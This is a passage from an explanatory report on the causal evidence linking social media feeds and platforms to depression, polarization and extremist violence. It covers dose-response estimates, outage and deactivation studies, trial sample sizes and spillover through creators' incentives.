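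This result conflicts with an assumption behind the researchers' estimate that Facebook could explain about 24 percent of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. Facebook's arrival raised the rate by 2.96 percentage points, out of a total rise of 12.15. The estimate assumes that the harm does not accumulate, that students' use of Facebook stayed similar and that its effect did not change. The researchers acknowledge that their results cast doubt on the first assumption. If harm accumulates, 24 percent could be too low, but it could be too high if students learned to cope with Facebook or moved to less harmful services.

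Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, questions whether the colleges are similar enough to compare. Facebook opened first at a group of elite universities, and much of the usable evidence comes from comparing their students with those at the last group of colleges to join, which included community colleges. Before Facebook existed, students in the first group had worse mental health than those in the last group, and the difference was about as large as the estimated effect. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 and is no longer statistically significant.

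Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group could make the estimate too low, because those students had the longest access and may have been more vulnerable. Eckles answered that a higher starting risk also makes the assumption of parallel trends more doubtful. The estimates of 0.085 and 0.059 could differ by chance, so the objection weakens the evidence for an effect but does not show there was none.

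Neither estimate can be used as the effect of a recommender, because Facebook at that time, as Eckles notes, had profiles and friends but no feed of content. If the estimate is right, the harm came from a social network without a ranked feed. Braghieri and colleagues think the likely cause was that students compared their own lives unfavorably with what their classmates posted.

### Paying people to leave

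Deactivation experiments test the reverse change by paying randomly chosen people to stop using a platform. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues reported an experiment in which people left Facebook for a month in the fall of 2018. Braghieri and colleagues put the effect on whether people had felt depressed in the past month at 0.09 standard deviations, compared with their own estimate of 0.07 for severe depression at the colleges.

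The similarity might mean that much of the harm appears and goes away quickly. It could also be a coincidence, because the studies covered different people and versions of Facebook about 13 years apart. The main sample in the 2018 experiment included only people who used Facebook for more than 15 minutes a day and would accept $102 to leave for a month. Those who left also knew they had left, which could have influenced how they said they felt.

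A deactivation experiment also can't show the effect of using Facebook for one hour less. People who quit lose their messages, event invitations and contact with friends as well as the feed. If the first half hour a day is mostly useful and the third hour is mostly harmful, quitting could have little effect even though a time limit would help.

In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2025), social media companies asked Judge Carolyn Kuhl to exclude the plaintiffs' expert opinions on whether social media can cause the alleged mental health harms at all (general causation). Kuhl ruled that jurors could hear expert testimony about social media's impact on young users, according to Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm* (2025).

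In March 2026, a federal judge excluded three opinions by two of the companies' experts from another trial (Daily Journal, *Defense experts barred in federal social media addiction trial*, 2026). In Los Angeles, a judge refused to overturn a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). That verdict concerned harm to one person, so it does not establish how much risk each hour of use adds for everyone else.

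### From an on/off experiment to an effect per unit

Researchers can sometimes estimate an effect per unit from an experiment that only switches something on or off. They use the random assignment as an "instrumental variable", something that changes the dose but has no other route to the outcome. The estimate is a simple ratio:

effect per unit = difference in average outcome between the groups / difference in average dose between the groups

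Each effect per post calculated from Piccardi and colleagues' trial is the difference between two groups' warmth towards their opponents, divided by the difference in the number of posts they saw. For example, if one group sees 30 more posts than the other and ends up 0.6 degrees warmer, the effect is 0.02 degrees per post.

Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, applied the method to news on Facebook. In early 2018, Levy recruited 37,494 American users and randomly offered them subscriptions to four liberal outlets, four conservative outlets or none. About half of those who received an offer subscribed to at least one. Facebook's software then selected which of the outlets' posts to show them.

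After about two months, 17,635 people answered a final survey. Offering people outlets from the other side, rather than their own, reduced affective polarization by 0.03 standard deviations (the intention-to-treat effect). The estimated effect on those who subscribed was 0.06, about twice as large because only about half did. On the 100-degree scale, the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties shrank by 0.58 degrees among everyone offered the other side's outlets and 0.96 among those who subscribed. For comparison, Levy cites a fall of 2.09 degrees in the 2018 deactivation experiment, although that result was not statistically significant.

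Levy estimated the effect per unit in a smaller group whose browsers recorded their feeds. The dose was the share of partisan news in a person's feed that came from the opposing political side. Raising that share by one standard deviation reduced polarization by 0.13 standard deviations, but the result was statistically significant only by a lenient standard.

This slope is valid only if the offer affected polarization entirely through the measured dose. Levy warns that the offers could have changed the feed in ways that a single number does not capture. People who received offers from the other side also seem to have used Facebook less. If using Facebook less reduces polarization by itself, the slope wrongly includes that reduction in the effect of the news mix. Dividing the effect of deactivating Facebook by the hours people gave up would have the same problem, since quitting changes much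 more than time spent on Facebook.

The slope also applies only to the people who responded to the offer and the range of doses the offer covered. In the table of curves above, the diminishing curve has an average slope of 0.0053 percentage points of risk per video between 10 and 100 videos, but 0.0003 between 500 and 1,000, about one-eighteenth as steep. Two perfect experiments on the same curve could therefore give very different effects per video if they covered different dose ranges.

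Levy's experiment allows a rare comparison between a causal slope and an ordinary correlation. Among people who received no offer, those who saw more news from the other side were less polarized. The slope from the experiment was 26 to 34 percent as steep as this correlation suggested. Most of the correlation therefore seems to reflect the kind of people who see such news, although some of it reflects the effect of the news. This result shows that a correlation can greatly overestimate an effect, although the causal share could be quite different for hours and depression.

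Levy then used the slope to estimate the effect of other feeds. A feed with an equal mix of news from both sides would shrink the gap in warmth by 3.94 degrees. A feed matching the mix people see on news sites outside Facebook would shrink it by only 0.24 to 0.62 degrees. The second comparison is closer to what Facebook adds, since few people read a balanced mix of news anywhere.

The experiment also shows how the recommender can change the dose. In the two weeks after the offers, people saw 64 more posts from outlets on their own side but only 31 more from outlets on the other side. Part of the gap arose because people were less willing to subscribe to the other side's outlets, but the largest part arose because Facebook's software showed subscribers fewer posts from those outlets. Levy could not estimate the effect of the posts that the software left out.

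### After exposure ends

A dose-response curve also needs a time scale, because the effect of a post may fade before the next one arrives. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested the illusory truth effect immediately, a day, a week and a month after people first saw the statements. Their analysis covered 567 people. The effect was present at every delay but shrank as the delay increased. Averaged across the delays, people's truth ratings were 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones.

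In Levy's experiment, the subscription offers' effect on which news sites people visited declined over the first six weeks but was still detectable after twelve. This doesn't show how long a post's effect lasts, because people who kept their subscriptions continued to see new posts. To measure that, researchers would have to remove the posts and survey people again later.

How quickly an effect fades can matter more than its original size. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, a week with fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party. The next table uses illustrative rates of fading to show what would happen if the same change continued for a year and each day's posts had the same initial effect.

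| Time for half of the effect to fade | Change in warmth after a year |
|---|---|
| One day | 2.1 degrees |
| One week | 4.2 degrees |
| 30 days | 14 degrees |
| Never | 110 degrees |

All four rows match the result after one week. If half of the effect fades each day, the trial measured nearly all of the long-term effect. If half takes 30 days to fade, it measured only about 15 percent. The last row is impossible, but a one-week trial cannot distinguish between the other three.

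Because harm fades, the number of people harmed at any one time also differs from the number harmed over a year. Suppose a feed makes 1,000 new people depressed each week and each of them recovers after four weeks. About 4,000 people are depressed because of the feed at any one time, but 52,000 become depressed over the year. If two platforms both had this effect, a researcher who compared the first figure from one with the second from the other would wrongly conclude that one harms thirteen times as many people.

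Some consequences outlast the change that caused them. A person who skips a vaccination because of a frightening headline may catch the disease even if the worry fades within a month. Exposure can also continue after someone switches off the recommender, as it did through the new accounts people followed in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. A survey soon after the switch would then not show how quickly the effects fade.

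## Rare and severe outcomes such as violent extremism

Most of the studies so far measured outcomes that many people could experience, such as low mood or cooler feelings towards the other party, but very few people commit political violence. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) used records of 3,335 attacks and other incidents aimed at refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Arson and assault accounted for 759 of them, or about one for every 108,000 residents. The calculations below therefore use a risk of 1 in 100,000.

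### What an average can hide

Extreme changes in very few people barely affect an average. If a feed moved one person in 100,000 from the bottom of a 100-point scale to the top, the average would rise by 0.001 points.

A small shift in everyone's attitudes could also greatly increase the number of people who become violent. Suppose that the disposition to violence follows a bell curve and that only the most disposed 1 in 100,000 people act on it. If a feed moved everyone towards violence by 0.12 standard deviations, with the threshold for acting unchanged, about 1.7 in 100,000 people would act. In a population of 200 million, that would mean about 1,400 additional people committing violence.

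Nyhan and colleagues' trial on Facebook could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but not smaller ones. It measured political attitudes, and nobody knows whether a disposition to violence changes with them or follows a bell curve. The example still shows that a trial's finding of a negligible average effect on attitudes can be correct even if the same feed raises the number of attacks by more than half.

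### How many people a study would need

A researcher could instead count violent acts directly. For rare outcomes, the number of people needed in each group of a trial is approximately:

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 + p2) / (p2 − p1)²

Here p1 and p2 are the risks in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual standard of statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. To detect a doubling of the risk from 1 to 2 in 100,000, the calculation is:

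7.84 × 0.00003 / 0.00001² = about 2.4 million people per group

The researcher would expect about 24 violent people in one group and 47 in the other. Detecting a 10 percent increase in risk would take about 165 million people per group.

The German figure is roughly 1 in 100,000 people over two years. At that rate, the most likely number of violent people among the 23,377 participants in Nyhan and colleagues' trial is zero. Among the trials of altered feeds, only Kalra's experiment in India, with 8 million users, had enough people to detect a doubling of that risk. But it lasted about a month, so far fewer cases would be expected than over two years.

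Finding no cases is also weak evidence of safety. If nobody in a sample of *n* people has an outcome, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n* at the 95 percent confidence level. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because a risk of 3/*n* would produce no cases in *n* people only about 5 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues' YouTube panel had 1,181 members. If researchers had checked and found that none of them later committed violence, the risk could still be as high as about 0.25 percent, which would mean about 500,000 violent people among 200 million users. Only about 12 members had a rabbit hole event that ended at an extremist channel. If none of those 12 had committed violence, the upper limit on their risk would be about 22 percent. To rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to follow 300,000 people and find no cases.

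### Belief, support and violence

Because violence is rare, researchers often study attitudes instead. A person can hold a radical belief, such as hostility to an ethnic group, without supporting violence, and can support violence without committing any. An increase in one of these doesn't show how much the others increased.

The gap can be large, as in the German data. The Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, had more than 420,000 followers. Even if a different follower had committed each of the 759 arsons and assaults, more than 99.8 percent of followers would have committed none.

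Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, reviewed 53 studies from before August 2020. They distinguished two outcomes. "Cognitive radicalization" means supporting, justifying or being willing to use violence for a cause, and "behavioral radicalization" means being involved in such violence. The table gives average correlations with 95 percent intervals.

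| Type of exposure | Supporting violence | Taking part in violence |
|---|---|---|
| Using Facebook | 0.02 (−0.07 to 0.11) | – |
| Time online | 0.05 (0.03 to 0.06) | – |
| Coming across radical content online (passive) | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.33) |
| Seeking out or engaging with it (active) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.29) | 0.28 (0.21 to 0.36) |

The kind of content evidently matters more than time online. But even a correlation of 0.24 means exposure statistically accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in support for violence. Radical attitudes correlate with radical behavior at only 0.30, so they account for 9 percent of the variation in behavior.

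The figures for taking part in violence are less reliable than they appear. Two of the four estimates for passive exposure measured general social media use rather than exposure to radical content. Most studies also relied on self-reported violence, which Wolfowicz and colleagues note can differ greatly from terrorism. The correlation for passive exposure was 0.32 in studies of self-reported violence and 0.13 in studies that compared terrorists with other people, although chance could explain the difference.

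None of these correlations can provide the risk per view needed for the chain. Studies of terrorists deliberately include a far higher proportion of them than a random sample would, and the size of a correlation depends on that proportion. As a rough illustration, suppose that 1 in 100,000 people commits violence and that everyone who does has watched an extremist channel. In Chen and colleagues' panel, 6.1 percent of people had watched one. If that share applied to the whole population, about 1 in 6,100 viewers would commit violence, so even a perfect record of who watched would be a very poor way to identify attackers.

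The correlations are also little evidence of cause. Nearly all the studies surveyed people only once, so their data can't show whether exposure or radicalization came first. People interested in a subject may also remember seeing more of it. One study that followed 1,501 people in Israel over time found no relation between exposure and later radical attitudes after controlling for earlier beliefs and exposure.

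The review found only four experimental reports, covering 12 samples and 3,196 people. A single exposure raised support for violence by 0.08 standard deviations on average, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.19. Among people with aggressive personalities, the estimate was 0.13 (0.01 to 0.25). Only one of the four reports used openly radical material, a six-minute propaganda video from the Islamic State. The others used news stories, political messages, or clips from action films and protests. The average is therefore weak evidence about the effect of extremist videos, and it doesn't measure the effect of watching them for months.

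### Attacks on refugees in Germany

Crime records can avoid the problem of sample size because they cover everyone in a town or country. Researchers can use them to compare places with more and less social media use, as Müller and Schwarz did for 4,466 German municipalities over 111 weeks.

The researchers used the weekly number of posts on the AfD's Facebook page containing the word "refugee" to measure national attention to the subject. To measure local exposure, they counted the people in each municipality who had posted, commented or liked something on the page. They then tested whether attacks rose more in high-exposure municipalities than in low-exposure ones during weeks with many posts about refugees. This comparison controls for permanent differences between municipalities and for anything that affects the whole country equally in a given week.

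The average municipality had three identifiable AfD-page users per 10,000 residents. In a busy week, with 123 more posts than a quiet one, attacks rose more in municipalities with 2.9 more users per 10,000 residents. The extra rise equaled 35 percent of the average attack rate, or about 12 percent for each additional user per 10,000 residents. The relation held for arson, assault and property damage, but not for incidents at demonstrations. Posts about other subjects, such as Islam or the European Union, did not predict attacks on refugees.

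A town with many AfD-page users may also have more people inclined to attack refugees. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018), a response to an earlier draft of the study, gives the example of the mass harassment of women in Cologne on New Year's Eve, which might have caused the spikes in both posts and attacks. If the harassment angered people most where the AfD was already strong, the study's comparison would not remove its effect.

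The 2019 draft partly addresses this. The AfD's share of the vote did not predict the extra attacks once the researchers accounted for page users. Adding 22 more local characteristics to the original seven reduced the estimate by about a quarter. The researchers also repeated the analysis with users of Nutella's German Facebook page, as a measure of Facebook use unrelated to politics. Marginal Revolution objected that this page had only 21,915 recorded interactions in Germany, or about five per municipality. Schwarz told Euronews (2018) that the aim was only to get a sense of general Facebook use.

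The better evidence comes from outages, which cut people off from Facebook for reasons unrelated to refugees. Attacks were about 40 percent below average in weeks with one of eight major Facebook outages. They were about 70 percent below average in the 313 cases where a municipality had a severe internet outage in a given week. During both kinds of outage, places with many users no longer had extra attacks in weeks when the AfD page was busy.

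The result for internet outages depends on very few attacks. The data cover nearly 496,000 combinations of municipality and week, with an average of one attack per 149 combinations. At that rate, only about two attacks would coincide with the 313 outages. Müller and Schwarz tested whether chance could explain the result by randomly assigning 313 imaginary outages 500 times. The real outages produced a stronger result than 97 percent of the imaginary sets. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. The Facebook outages involve more attacks, about 240 at the average rate, but cover only eight weeks.

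Marginal Revolution also doubts that losing access to Facebook for a few days would make racist feelings subside. It suggests that attackers used Facebook to organize, as they might once have used the telephone. If so, the outages are evidence of how attackers coordinate rather than of how posts change minds. *Fanning the flames of hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2021), the published version, describes social media as a way for extreme views to spread. The 2019 draft says that social media does not create such crimes "out of thin air".

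Timing is a more serious problem for counting victims. Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019) point out in *Social Media and Xenophobia* that posts might move attacks to particular days without adding to the total. If a group that would have attacked a shelter in March does so in February, the weekly data show an effect even though no additional people are harmed.

Press coverage of the 2018 draft focused on a 50 percent rise in attacks where Facebook use was one standard deviation above average. According to Marginal Revolution, the researchers also told the *New York Times* that the effect accounted for one-tenth of all anti-refugee violence. The 50 percent figure compares places, while the one-tenth figure is an attributable fraction for the whole country. One-tenth of the recorded incidents is about 330 over two years, most of them property damage.

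Müller and Schwarz later studied Twitter and anti-Muslim hate crimes in the United States. *A comment on "From Hashtag to Hate Crime"* (Akhtar, Hoang-Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated their analysis and confirmed that one standard deviation more Twitter use is associated with 32 percent more hate crimes. This makes a calculation error unlikely, but it does not test the analysis's causal assumptions.

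### Hate crime in Russian cities

Bursztyn and colleagues looked for longer-lasting effects, using chance differences between cities in the uptake of VKontakte (VK), Russia's equivalent of Facebook. Pavel Durov launched VK in 2006 while he was a student at Saint Petersburg State University, and most of its first users were fellow students. Their friends and relatives back home also tended to join early. Cities that happened to send more students to the university while Durov was there therefore had more VK users long afterwards.

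Cities that send many students to a leading university might differ from other cities in many ways, so the researchers accounted for how many students each city had sent several years before and after Durov's time. This left the extra VK use linked to Durov's own cohort. They compared it with hate crimes in 625 cities between 2007 and 2015, using records from SOVA, an independent Russian organization.

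The effect of VK use on hate crime depended on how nationalist a city already was, as measured by the 2003 vote for Rodina, an openly xenophobic party. Where Rodina had done best, 10 percent more VK users led to 21.7 percent more hate crime, while the effect was close to zero where it had done worst. Averaged over all cities, the researchers found no consistent effect, but they could not rule out a large one.

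The result was stronger for crimes with several perpetrators, which suggests that VK helped violent people find one another. It also appeared for ethnic hate crimes with a single perpetrator, so coordination probably does not explain all of it.

To test for persuasion, the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities. They asked how many statements on a list each person agreed with, but not which ones. For a random half of the sample, the list included an extra statement about feeling annoyance or dislike toward some ethnicities. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. By this measure, about 38 percent agreed, compared with 33 percent of those the researchers asked directly.

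The estimate that 10 percent more VK users raised agreement by 9.5 percentage points seems too large. If the same relation held for larger increases, doubling the number of users would raise agreement from 38 percent to more than 100 percent. The direction of the effect may be right, but the estimate of its size is not reliable enough to scale up.

Durov's classmates predict VK use only moderately well, which can bias this kind of estimate. Their predictive strength measured 16, below the 23 that a common rule of thumb requires. Bursztyn and colleagues report intervals designed to remain valid in this situation, and the 90 percent interval for the survey result lies above zero.

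SOVA may also be more likely to record crimes that people discuss online, so more VK users could mean more recorded crimes without more actual ones. If so, the effect should be greatest in small towns with few news outlets and should grow as VK spreads. The researchers found neither pattern. They also found no similar effect for 2004 to 2006, a period mostly before VK existed, although the records for those years are incomplete.

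### Separating the recommender from the platform

Both studies measure the effect of social media as a whole, not of the recommender alone. An internet outage cuts off private messages, group pages and event invitations along with the ranked feed. The Russian comparison is between cities with more and fewer VK users, so it captures the effect of everything those users did on the site. The recommender played no part in a crime if the attackers met in a group they had searched for by name, but it might have been essential if VK or Facebook had suggested the group. Its share of the total effect could be anywhere from none to all, or negative if the ranking hid some of the worst posts.

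Changing the content while leaving the platform in place comes somewhat closer to isolating the effect of recommendations. A 2023 study cited by Bursztyn and colleagues found that a German law requiring large social media companies to remove hateful posts reduced both the toxicity of posts and the number of hate crimes. But deleting a post also removes it from searches and group pages, so the study still does not isolate the effect of recommending it.

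In *Bursting the Bubble on Echo Chambers of Radicalization*, Wolfowicz describes an experiment in which researchers recruited new Twitter users and randomly assigned some of them to suppress personalization. These users signed up with new email addresses, declined every automated recommendation and disabled the personalization settings. After three months, both groups answered questions about whether terrorism can be justified. The journal article on the experiment, *Examining the interactive effects of the filter bubble and the echo chamber*, describes the outcome more specifically as justification for suicide bombings.

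The reported effect depended on the shape of each person's network. Suppressing personalization lowered the odds of justifying terrorism among people whose networks were less insular. Network density, or how many of a person's contacts were connected to one another, made a similar difference.

This result could be confounded despite random assignment. The participants were new to Twitter and built their networks during the experiment, so turning down recommendations probably affected whom they followed. People with outward-looking networks in one group may therefore differ from people with such networks in the other. The experiment is useful evidence that personalization can affect support for violence, but it doesn't give an average effect that applies to all users. It also measured only opinions about violence, not violent acts.

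### Whether exposure finds violent people or creates them

Suppose 10,000 people in a population of a million watch a lot of extremist video, and 10 of them commit violence. Among the other 990,000 people, 10 also commit violence. Heavy viewers are then about 100 times as likely to commit violence as everyone else.

Two explanations fit these data equally well. The first is that the videos attracted people who were already going to be violent. The same 10 heavy viewers would have committed violence without the videos, so the videos caused none of it. The second is that the videos led ordinary people to violence. Without the videos, heavy viewers would have had the same risk as everyone else, and only about 0.1 cases would have occurred among them on average, so the videos caused nearly all 10.

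Several findings support the first explanation. In Chen and colleagues' panel, hostile attitudes recorded in 2018 predicted who watched extremist channels in 2020. Wolfowicz and colleagues cite other studies in which radical beliefs predicted later engagement with radical content. They add that a third factor, such as poor self-control or a taste for excitement, might lead people to both extremist material and violence. *Terrorism and the internet*, a 2022 review, reports a general consensus that the internet is more a facilitator or catalyst than a driving cause.

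However, a catalyst can still cause harm in the counterfactual sense, meaning that the harm would not have happened without it. Someone might have hated refugees for years but never attacked one until a post named a target or a group offered company. The Russian results fit this pattern, since VK raised hate crime only where nationalism was already strong. The larger experimental effect among aggressive people fits it too, although the two estimates in the review are too imprecise to show a real difference.

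Wolfowicz and colleagues found that exposure to radical content correlated about equally with attitudes and behavior, whereas risk factors for radicalization usually correlate more strongly with attitudes. This could mean that exposure helps turn existing attitudes into action, but that is uncertain because the data include many self-reports of violence.

The dispute therefore depends on how many attackers would have acted without the videos. Evidence that they already held extreme views is not enough to settle it. If 7 of the 10 violent viewers would have acted anyway, the videos caused the other 3 cases, even if all 10 were extremists before they watched anything.

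Terrorism offenders' own accounts are of limited help. In interviews that Wolfowicz and colleagues cite, dozens of imprisoned offenders said that the media had little influence on their own beliefs but a strong influence on other people's. People in general tend to say this, so the offenders' answers are weak evidence that the media had little influence on their beliefs.

### What data would answer the question

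One useful source would record people's attitudes and past violence before exposure, then everything the recommender offered them, what they watched and what they did over the following years. Researchers could check whether people's views hardened before or after extremist recommendations appeared. That would rule out some mistaken explanations, but order alone would not prove that the recommendations changed people's views, because growing interest can also lead to more viewing.

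Comparing violent extremists with non-violent ones who hold similar beliefs would show what distinguishes those who commit violence. Wolfowicz and colleagues consider the shortage of such studies a major gap. Platform records of what each person saw would be much better evidence than their memories, though the two groups could still differ in unmeasured ways.

Random assignment would deal with that problem. A platform could remove extremist recommendations for a random half of its users and follow both halves through police or court records. If the recommendations cause violence rather than only reaching people who would act anyway, violence would be less common in the half without them. Researchers could then check whether the difference came mainly from users who already held extreme views. They would need to follow people long enough to tell a prevented attack from a delayed one. Removing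 recommendations also avoids the ethical problem of deliberately showing people propaganda.

A platform may be able to use a past experiment instead of starting a new trial. The 2.4 million people per group in the earlier calculation are needed only to produce about 70 violent cases in total. Suppose a platform once gave a random half of its users a version with fewer extremist recommendations, kept it running for long enough and saved the assignments. Researchers could start with people later convicted of attacks and look up which version each had. If the usual version doubled the risk, about two-thirds of the attackers would have had it, and around 70 attackers would be enough to distinguish that from an even split. The platform would have to let researchers match its accounts to criminal records, which raises serious privacy concerns.

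## Effects on people outside the exposed group

Suppose a platform removes extremist recommendations for a random half of its users and measures harm in both halves. Someone who still receives the recommendations might send a video to a friend in the other half, and the video might harm the friend. The recommendations would then harm people in both halves, so the difference between the halves would underestimate the total harm.

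Experiments on individual users assume that this does not happen. More exactly, they assume that each person's outcome depends on which feed that person receives and not on which feeds other people receive. Statisticians call this assumption "no interference". On social media, it can fail in at least three ways:

- Exposed users post and talk. They may pass on a video, write angrier posts of their own, or repeat a claim to their family.
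- Creators learn what the ranking rewards. If angry videos get more views, people who make videos for a living have a reason to make more of them.
- The supply of content changes for everyone. Posts that creators write with the ranking in mind also reach people who use a chronological feed. Readers' reactions matter too, because the software uses them to rank posts for others. In a model of this feedback loop by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement*, giving more weight to likes and reshares increases misinformation.

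### Why a small trial can miss a large effect

A hypothetical platform has a million users, each of whom sees 10 hostile posts a day. One view in 100,000 harms the viewer, so these posts harm 36,500 people a year. Engineers design a new ranking that moves some hostile posts down, so each user sees 9.5 a day. They test it for a year on 1 percent of users, or 10,000 people, and compare them with another 10,000 who keep the old ranking.

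On average, 347 people in the test group would come to harm, compared with 365 in the other group. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time, so the engineers would probably find no significant effect.

Creators would hardly notice the test. Their hostile posts would lose 5 percent of their views among 1 percent of users, or one view in 2,000 overall. If everyone received the new ranking, the posts would lose one view in 20. Suppose this leads creators to write a fifth fewer hostile posts. Users would then see 7.6 a day, and the posts would harm 27,740 people a year. The new ranking would protect 8,760 people a year, nearly five times the 1,825 predicted from a perfect measurement of the direct effect.

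A larger trial would still miss effects that reach both groups. If half of all users received the new ranking, creators might write fewer hostile posts, and both groups would see fewer of them. Comparing the groups would measure only the effect of the difference in ranking. Researchers can instead compare whole towns or cities, as the studies of hate crime in Germany and Russia did. This measures spillover within each place, but not changes in what creators produce for the whole country.

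A small trial can also overestimate how many people a change protects. Suppose a new ranking demotes posts that contain certain insults, and in a small trial it cuts the hostile posts users see from 10 a day to 5. Once every user has the new ranking, creators have a reason to reword their posts. If half of the missing hostile posts return in new wording, users see 7.5 a day. The change then protects about 9,100 people a year, half of the 18,250 estimated from the trial.

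Kalra's experiment in India, reported in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, gave random posts to only 1 percent of the platform's users, which left creators' incentives unchanged. Users rarely follow one another, so neither group's behavior had much effect on the other's feeds. The 27 percent fall in toxic posts viewed therefore estimates, with little bias from spillovers, what happens when a few people lose their personalized feeds. If everyone lost them, creators might make different posts, and the fall could be larger or smaller.

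The experiment probably affected people outside both groups. Users typically share the platform's posts on other services, such as WhatsApp, and users with random feeds shared 20 percent fewer toxic posts. The results do not include any benefit to the people who would otherwise have received those posts.

### Ranking as selection

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary for the HKS Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds focus on whether ranking changes the reader and overlook how it changes the supply of messages. Clementson describes ranking as a "selection environment". It rewards some messages, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone. Short trials, such as those on Facebook and X, could therefore give mixed results even if ranking does serious harm.

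Clementson's argument is logically sound. As Milli and colleagues noted about Twitter, ranking may change what people write, and a comparison of ranked and chronological feeds would miss this because the same posts appear in both. But a trial's inability to detect an effect is not evidence that the effect exists. The argument still needs evidence that creators respond to ranking strongly enough to change what people see. Their response could also make the available content less hostile, for example if a ranking rewards cooking videos more than political ones.

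### Whether YouTube channels lead or follow

Chandio and Nithyanand also looked for influence between channels and viewers, using the same 52 people whose views became more extreme and 286 whose views stayed about the same. Over the year, videos from the 34 channels that the first group watched unusually heavily contained 39.8 percent more angry language than videos from the 203 channels it watched less than average. Subject matter could explain much of this difference, since only 34 percent of the less-watched channels were news channels, about half the share among the heavily watched ones.

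The researchers then tested whether changes in production came before changes in viewing. For each day, they measured six kinds of language in the videos that channels published and in the videos people watched. Production "Granger-causes" viewing if past production improves a prediction of today's viewing beyond what past viewing predicts. They ran the same test in the other direction, and excluded videos that participants had watched from the production data. The table lists the significant results.

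| | Production predicts later viewing | Viewing predicts later production |
|---|---|---|
| More extreme group | Anger, power, references to out-groups | Anger |
| Unchanged group | None | Negative sentiment, references to out-groups |

Chandio and Nithyanand conclude that production mostly leads viewing in the more extreme group, while for anger each leads the other. Clementson's mechanism requires creators to respond to what attracts an audience. The right-hand column tests for this, and three of its 12 tests were significant.

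That is weak support. The researchers ran 24 tests, of which about one would be significant by chance. But for each test they reported whichever time lag gave the strongest result, and the reported lags range from one to five days. If they tried all five lags and the results for different lags were unrelated, five or six tests would be significant by chance, about as many as the six that were. Results for neighboring lags are usually related, so the number expected by chance is probably lower than that, but still more than one.

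News could also produce these patterns. Anger in both production and viewing rose around the Russian invasion of Ukraine. If channels react to an event on Monday and viewers react on Thursday, production will appear to drive viewing even if the event drove both. Chandio and Nithyanand acknowledge that their method does not establish causality.

Creators also could not have seen what these 52 people watched, so the group's viewing can only be a proxy for what a much larger audience watched. The study did not measure how YouTube ranked videos, and a lag of a few days is too short to show creators changing their style over months or years. A better test would change the ranking for the audiences of randomly chosen creators and record what those creators made next.

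### Whether seeing toxic posts makes people write them

Evidence that exposed users change what they post is stronger, because it comes from a randomized experiment. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter ads. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts, comments and replies from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them. This continued for six weeks.

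Software gave each text a score from 0 to 1, meant to predict the share of human raters who would call it toxic. The extension hid text that scored above 0.3. This removed about 7 percent of the content but lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73 percent. The platforms' software kept offering both groups equally toxic content.

The researchers then scored what participants wrote themselves.

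| | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average toxicity of participants' posts and comments | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
| Change when the extension hid toxic content | −0.011 | −0.019 | −0.037 |
| Change as a share of the average | −30% | −25% | −46% |
| Statistically significant | Yes | Yes | No |

The estimated fall was largest on YouTube, but it was not statistically significant. Participants commented there much less often, so the estimate is very imprecise and compatible with a large fall, no change or a rise. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest instead that there was no significant effect because people go to YouTube to watch videos. The Twitter estimate is the most precise, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 10 to 41 percent.

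The Twitter figures allow a rough calculation of how far such an effect could spread. The toxicity of what people saw there fell by 0.048 and the toxicity of what they wrote by 0.019, or 0.4 times as much. Suppose a new ranking lowers the toxicity of everyone's feed by 0.01, and that users like these write everything in it. Their own posts become 0.004 less toxic, which makes other people's feeds less toxic, which improves those people's posts, and so on:

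total fall = 0.01 / (1 − 0.4) = about 0.017

A small trial would measure only the direct effect, but the total is two-thirds larger. If such users write only a quarter of what people see, the ratio falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the total falls to about 0.011, so the spillover adds only a ninth to the direct effect. Both totals assume that people respond equally strongly in every round.

Kalra's results suggest a weaker response than the browser experiment found. A model fitted to the Indian data implies that a 1 percent fall in exposure to toxic posts reduces toxic sharing by only 0.16 percent. In the browser experiment, the toxicity of what people wrote fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in the toxicity of what they saw. Forwarding a post differs from writing one, so both estimates could be right.

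The browser experiment does not show why people wrote less toxic posts. They may have become calmer or had fewer insults to answer. In a final survey, the two groups did not differ significantly in how toxic they rated seven sample posts, so there is no sign that their standards had changed. But only about half of the participants answered that survey.

Some of the toxic writing may also have moved elsewhere. Participants for whom the extension hid toxic posts spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other sites, mostly social media, where it hid nothing and the researchers did not score what participants wrote. The experiment supports the idea that reading toxic posts leads people to write them, but it did not follow the people who read participants' posts, so it cannot show whether the less toxic posts affected them.

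### What simulations can add

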